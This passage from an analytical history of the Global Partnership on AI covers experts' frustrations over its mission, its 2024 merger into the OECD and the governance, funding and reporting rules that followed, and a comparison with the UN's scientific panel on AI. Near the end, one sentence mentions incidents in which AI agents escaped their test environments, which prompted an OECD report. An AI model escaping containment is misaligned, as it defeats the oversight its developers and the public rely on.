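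These results come from the experts' own report, which lists what they produced and how it served GPAI's priorities but contains much less about whether governments or companies changed anything as a result. Its main recommendation was for governments to work more closely with the experts in 2023 and "adopt" individual projects by joining their steering groups or helping to expand them. This suggests that after two years of work, many projects still lacked a government prepared to use them.

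### The dispute over GPAI's mission

According to Brookings, experts joined GPAI believing they would make policy recommendations and take part in international policymaking. Governments, including the United States and some large European countries, had insisted from the start that policy and norms were for officials with formal mandates, who met at places such as the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted GPAI to supply technical tools for putting policy into practice. Brookings writes that this confusion over GPAI's role frustrated the experts and left GPAI with few useful results.

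The experts' reports support the first part of this account better than the second. In the foreword to the 2022 report, Joanna Shields, a technology executive who chaired the Multistakeholder Expert Group, wrote that GPAI's role was to "set the standards for using this rapidly-developing technology", but the Council approved almost the opposite in Tokyo. She also appealed to governments on the experts' behalf: "We need to trust them, listen to them".

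The 2022 report made policy recommendations anyway. It recommended that governments consider a formal framework for regulating AI or guidelines for industry, and that they take a broader view of data rights in data protection law and economic regulation. These recommendations were worded cautiously, usually as things that members "should consider".

The experts produced a good deal, as the climate, workplace and small-business projects show, so "few useful results" is too harsh a judgment of their output, though it is fairer about how much of their work governments took up. In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), Shields's successor, Inma Martinez, claimed more success with governments, writing that experts had presented some of their work to the US Congress and the European Commission, and that it had gone into "Executive Orders and AI directives". Martinez did not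 name the orders or directives, so the extent of this influence is hard to judge.

The same report shows that much could depend on personal contact between experts and governments. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, American members asked the experts to change their plans and quickly analyze the problems generative AI would cause. Martinez said the experts could react because the new chair had a direct relationship with one of the members. The experts held an open meeting with governments on 15 May 2023 and later proposed a joint project on generative AI across the working groups. This work was closer to the advisory panel of 2018 than the portal for small businesses was, and it was requested by the United States, the country that had most wanted to limit GPAI's role.

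The experts had more trouble with their own initiatives. Martinez wrote that they and the support centres had "fought hard" for a workshop in Montréal in September 2023, where governments and experts could design projects together. The idea had come from CEIMIA in earlier years. The organisers cancelled the session on climate change, one of GPAI's official priorities, because too few people were interested.

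The OECD had expected the division between applied work and policy to help both organisations. In June 2020 it argued that GPAI's projects would strengthen the evidence for the OECD's policy analysis, and that its policy work would inform GPAI's discussions. It also expected hosting to help it spread and implement its own standards. Some experts belonged to both GPAI and the OECD's expert network, as GPAI noted on its website, so ideas could move between them without a formal procedure. The joint report on computing is the clearest example of the exchange working as planned.

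However, the OECD produced practical products as well as policy. According to Brookings, it "filled the vacuum" with a definition of AI, a way to classify AI systems, work on tracking AI incidents and a collection of tools for problems such as biased training data. Experts who wanted their work to have an effect were drawn to the OECD. GPAI had agreed to leave policy to others and to avoid duplicating the OECD's programme, but its host was now producing the kind of tools that were supposed to be GPAI's speciality.

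Governments still appear to have been more responsible than the OECD for narrowing GPAI's mission. American negotiators had ruled out a policy-making role in May 2020, before Canada, France and the OECD had finished the hosting terms, and only governments could vote on the Terms of 2022. Wyckoff had an interest in blaming governments and GPAI's structure rather than his former employer, but the American statements from 2020 support him on this point. The OECD made the governments' choice easier because they could already make AI policy among themselves there, with staff and committees they knew, and did not need a panel of independent experts to do it. A host with no AI programme would have competed less with GPAI for topics and experts, but it could not have given the experts a policy role that governments refused.

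## The end of the hosting arrangement and the merger with the OECD, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 GPAI's members tried and failed to negotiate a new hosting memorandum to follow the one due to end that December. They extended the old arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024, to give themselves time to agree on a longer-term model. At the New Delhi summit in December they also accepted a proposal from India, which held the chair, for a small working group on GPAI's future.

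### Two options and a deadline

Eighteen members initially joined the group, which met five times between January and May 2024. According to the concept note that GPAI's secretariat wrote at members' request, the group put two options to the Executive Council on 7 March. GPAI could keep its governance and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint body and asked the group to work out the details, on condition that GPAI kept its identity and brand.

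The concept note, the ministers' declaration of July 2024 and Brookings' account of the merger do not explain why the 2023 talks failed or identify which governments preferred which option. India's position is the most puzzling. In October 2023 its officials had hoped for a GPAI with an "independent identity", and in December ministers in New Delhi promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". They repeated that phrase in the declaration announcing the merger (GPAI, 2024). A secretariat outside the OECD would seem to fit the promise better.

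However, India's Press Information Bureau presented the agreement as a sign of Indian leadership. Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024) describes six months of negotiation in which the Indian IT ministry tried to bring OECD countries into GPAI and give the Global South a larger role. India may have cared more about GPAI's size than about where its staff worked. Firstpost also names eight countries that agreed to the plan, including the United States, France and Canada. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources confirms Australia's support. But their support for the final plan in July does not show what they had wanted in March.

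The short deadline probably helped the OECD, because after 7 March members had less than four months to find another legal home, hire staff and raise money before the hosting arrangement ended. Even the joint plan was barely ready in time. The Executive Council approved it on 26 June, and ministers then had two days to comment, with silence counting as consent. They announced the merger at a meeting in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July.

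### How the integrated partnership works

The merged body, which the concept note calls an integrated partnership, has three governing bodies. The most important is the Plenary, where all member governments meet at least twice a year to approve the work programme, the budget, new members and reports. Ministers meet as the Council, normally once a year, to give general direction. A Steering Group prepares decisions but cannot take any. It includes some of the governments, the three Expert Support Centres, the co-chairs of the expert groups, and representatives of business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community. Its non-government members can also speak in the Plenary, but only governments can make decisions there.

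GPAI now follows the OECD's rules of procedure and financial regulations. It decides by consensus, whereas the 2022 Terms had allowed a two-thirds majority, so every government has in effect gained a veto.

Six members did not belong to the OECD when the partnership began: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The concept note promises them "equal footing" with other members in discussions, decisions and the work programme. The drafters clarified the provisions on equal footing and control of the budget at a member's request. The OECD was also arranging to make nationals of the six countries eligible for jobs in the secretariat. The guarantee of equal footing applies only within the partnership. The Plenary approves GPAI's budget, but that budget becomes part of the OECD's overall budget, which only OECD members adopt.

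The money comes mainly from the core budget of the OECD's AI programme. Members that do not pay into that budget owe an annual fee of €20,000, compared with the €54,000 that members had been contributing to GPAI's secretariat. The three support centres still depend on Canada, France and Japan for their funding.

The merger also combined GPAI's experts, about 150 people by CEIMIA's count in March 2024, with the OECD's expert network. Governments nominate experts to the joint community, and the secretariat may invite others to balance disciplines, regions and gender. Experts no longer have fixed terms, and the concept note has no equivalent of the old competition in which experts could nominate themselves.

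### Two routes for a report

The Responsible AI group proposed a project on gender equality and diversity for 2023, which led to a long report and a policy guide. The project drew on consultations with more than 200 people from over 50 countries, according to CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* (2025). If experts proposed a similar project under the 2024 rules, it could follow one of two routes.

| Stage | Under the GPAI name | Under the affiliated brand |
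|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The project must fit the work programme that the Plenary has approved | Experts, with or without a support centre, propose work outside the programme or complementary to it |
| Early review | The Steering Group and then the Plenary comment on an outline | All members have three weeks to comment on the proposal and its use of the brand |
| Drafting | The secretariat writes the report in consultation with experts | The experts develop the report, and a support centre may help |
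| Approval | The Plenary must approve the text by consensus | No Plenary vote |
| Money | The partnership's budget | Other sources |
| Publication | GPAI and OECD logos, on a site that the OECD hosts | A separate logo and design that show a link to GPAI |

Under the affiliated brand, the experts keep much of their earlier freedom, since the concept note gives governments a right to comment on a proposal but does not mention a right to refuse it. However, governments have not endorsed the result and do not pay for it from the common budget.

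A report on gender equality might well have trouble on the first route. When the Council met in Belgrade on 4 December 2024, one unnamed delegation put on record that it understood "gender" in the ministers' declaration as the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court defines it, in terms of two sexes. The summary record of GPAI (2025) shows that this did not prevent agreement on the declaration, which was short. A full report would contain many more sentences that a government could object to, and any one government could withhold its approval.

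In July, GPAI's ministers reaffirmed their commitment to the OECD's recommendation on AI and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. In Belgrade in December, someone suggested mentioning the UNESCO recommendation again, but the chair replied that members were "not fully aligned" and left it out.

### What GPAI lost and gained

GPAI lost the most independence in the drafting of its reports. The 2022 Terms had kept the secretariat out of the substance, but it now writes the reports that carry GPAI's name, and governments approve them. The two organisations' logos, side by side, have replaced the old disclaimer. Karine Perset, the acting head of the OECD's AI division, represented the secretariat at the Belgrade meeting.

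Despite its formal independence, GPAI had not gained much influence, which is the main argument for the merger. Brookings argues that GPAI's work now has a direct channel into the OECD's policy recommendations and non-binding standards, because the OECD's working party on AI governance takes part in the same meetings. It also expects the OECD's mix of regular dues and voluntary contributions to end the funding uncertainty that had led GPAI to lose staff. It estimates that any new international body needs at least five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. Even if all 29 members had paid €54,000, GPAI's secretariat would have received less than €1.6 million a year.

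The OECD's revisions of its Recommendation on AI show how much influence such a channel can have. On 8 November 2023, while GPAI's future was still unsettled, the OECD Council changed the definition of an AI system. The new definition covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. It adds "content" to the 2019 list of outputs, so that generative AI is clearly included, and allows for implicit objectives. In its five-year review of the Recommendation, the OECD (2024) reported that the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention had both adopted the new definition. The review is a self-assessment, but this kind of influence is easy to check, and GPAI's experts could not point to anything comparable.

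The OECD made a broader revision on 3 May 2024, adding references to misinformation, intentional and unintentional misuse, and environmental sustainability. Under the revised text, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Governments should also make their AI rules work together across borders, a response to the growing number of national policies.

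GPAI's members as a group had no vote on either revision of the Recommendation, although it defines their shared values. India, Senegal and Serbia had not signed it by the end of 2023. They had accepted the principles through a copy annexed to GPAI's 2022 Terms, which predated both revisions. The merger gave them an equal say over GPAI's reports but not over the Recommendation underlying those reports, which the OECD Council can still amend without them.

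The merger expanded GPAI from 28 countries and the European Union to 44 countries, but all 16 newcomers were OECD members, so the share of countries from outside the OECD fell from about a fifth to a seventh. Consensus decision-making protects this minority from being outvoted but does not help it get its own priorities adopted.

Official texts show signs of unease about the merger but no open criticism. Besides the clarifications on equal footing, members insisted on more detail about the support centres' role before approving the plan. Five months after the merger, ministers confirmed the name GPAI in the Belgrade declaration of GPAI (2024) "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". They also praised Serbia's "continued effort to drive consensus" on the new model, which suggests that the model was not yet fully settled.

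### GPAI in 2025 and 2026

Serbia and Slovakia co-chaired GPAI in 2025, and the Council planned to meet in Bratislava at the end of that year. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists no declaration from 2025 or 2026. The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs. The co-chairs issued a statement, which is weaker than a declaration because it does not need every government's agreement.

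Malta and Saudi Arabia joined at that meeting. With them, GPAI has 46 member countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Firstpost had reported a goal of 65 countries by February 2025, so growth has been much slower than India hoped. The eight members from outside the OECD owe a combined €160,000 a year, so the OECD's budget covers most of the cost.

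New members must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, nominate competent experts and show "a proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights". Governments admitted Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, by consensus, which suggests that they read these conditions generously. In 2019 and 2020, American officials had valued the OECD and GPAI as forums for countries with democratic values.

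The United States sent a delegation to Belgrade in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and the OECD still listed it as a member in 2026. US activity since Belgrade is less clear, because the co-chairs' statement from New Delhi does not name the delegations that took part.

In that statement, GPAI (2026) lists the projects that governments wanted to prioritise:

- tracking national AI policies, with new live data on computing capacity and investment
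- wider use of the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary G7 code for developers of advanced AI
- analysis of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy
- more open-source tools in a catalogue for trustworthy AI
- a toolkit to help governments design AI policy, developed partly with countries outside GPAI
- a study of AI in agriculture and other priority sectors

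Several of these extend existing OECD products, including the policy database and the catalogue, and work on them continued through the year. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, the first in a series on reports that organisations submitted under a revised Hiroshima framework, appeared on a website with a joint OECD and GPAI logo. In December 2026 the OECD published *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* on the same site, in response to incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments. GPAI is therefore connected to current policy questions, but mostly through work that the OECD could have done under its own name.

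The more experimental work has moved to the support centres. According to CEIMIA, the OECD coordinates policy projects that have governments' consensus, while the centres in Montréal, Paris and Tokyo run "more exploratory" applied projects under the associated brand. The centres can develop an idea at a workshop, test it, put it into practice and teach others to use it. In May 2026 the Montréal centre announced a workshop on tools for governing AI. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) describes the workshop as "associated with" GPAI. At the New Delhi Council, the centres reported on pilots, competitions and work with young people, separately from the OECD's update on the main programme.

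### The UN's scientific panel

By then the UN had set up a body closer to what Canada and France had proposed in 2018. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 (OECD, *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, 2026). Its 40 members are to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and publish a report every year.

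Governments have less control over choosing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI than over choosing GPAI's experts. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly appointed them as a group in February 2026, and they serve for three years in a personal capacity. GPAI has more than 500 experts, who have no fixed term, and most join after a government nominates them.

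Politics still played a part in the appointments. Ukraine abstained because it had "serious reservations" about an expert nominated by Russia, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine said the expert helped to manage a state-owned bank.

Both bodies depend on a larger organisation for staff, GPAI on the OECD and the panel on the UN Secretariat. They differ mainly in who controls the reports. GPAI's secretariat drafts them and governments must approve them, whereas the UN panel issues its own. The panel's members still had to decide on their methods when they took office, and Britain's representative urged them to "agree between themselves" on how to write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

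The United States opposed the panel from the start of its work. The US representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies of strategic importance. The panel has no power to regulate. The United States had raised much the same fear about GPAI in 2020, before securing a promise that GPAI would not make policy.

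This time only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the appointments, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The United States could force a vote in the General Assembly but not stop the appointments, whereas in GPAI's Plenary its objection alone could block a report.
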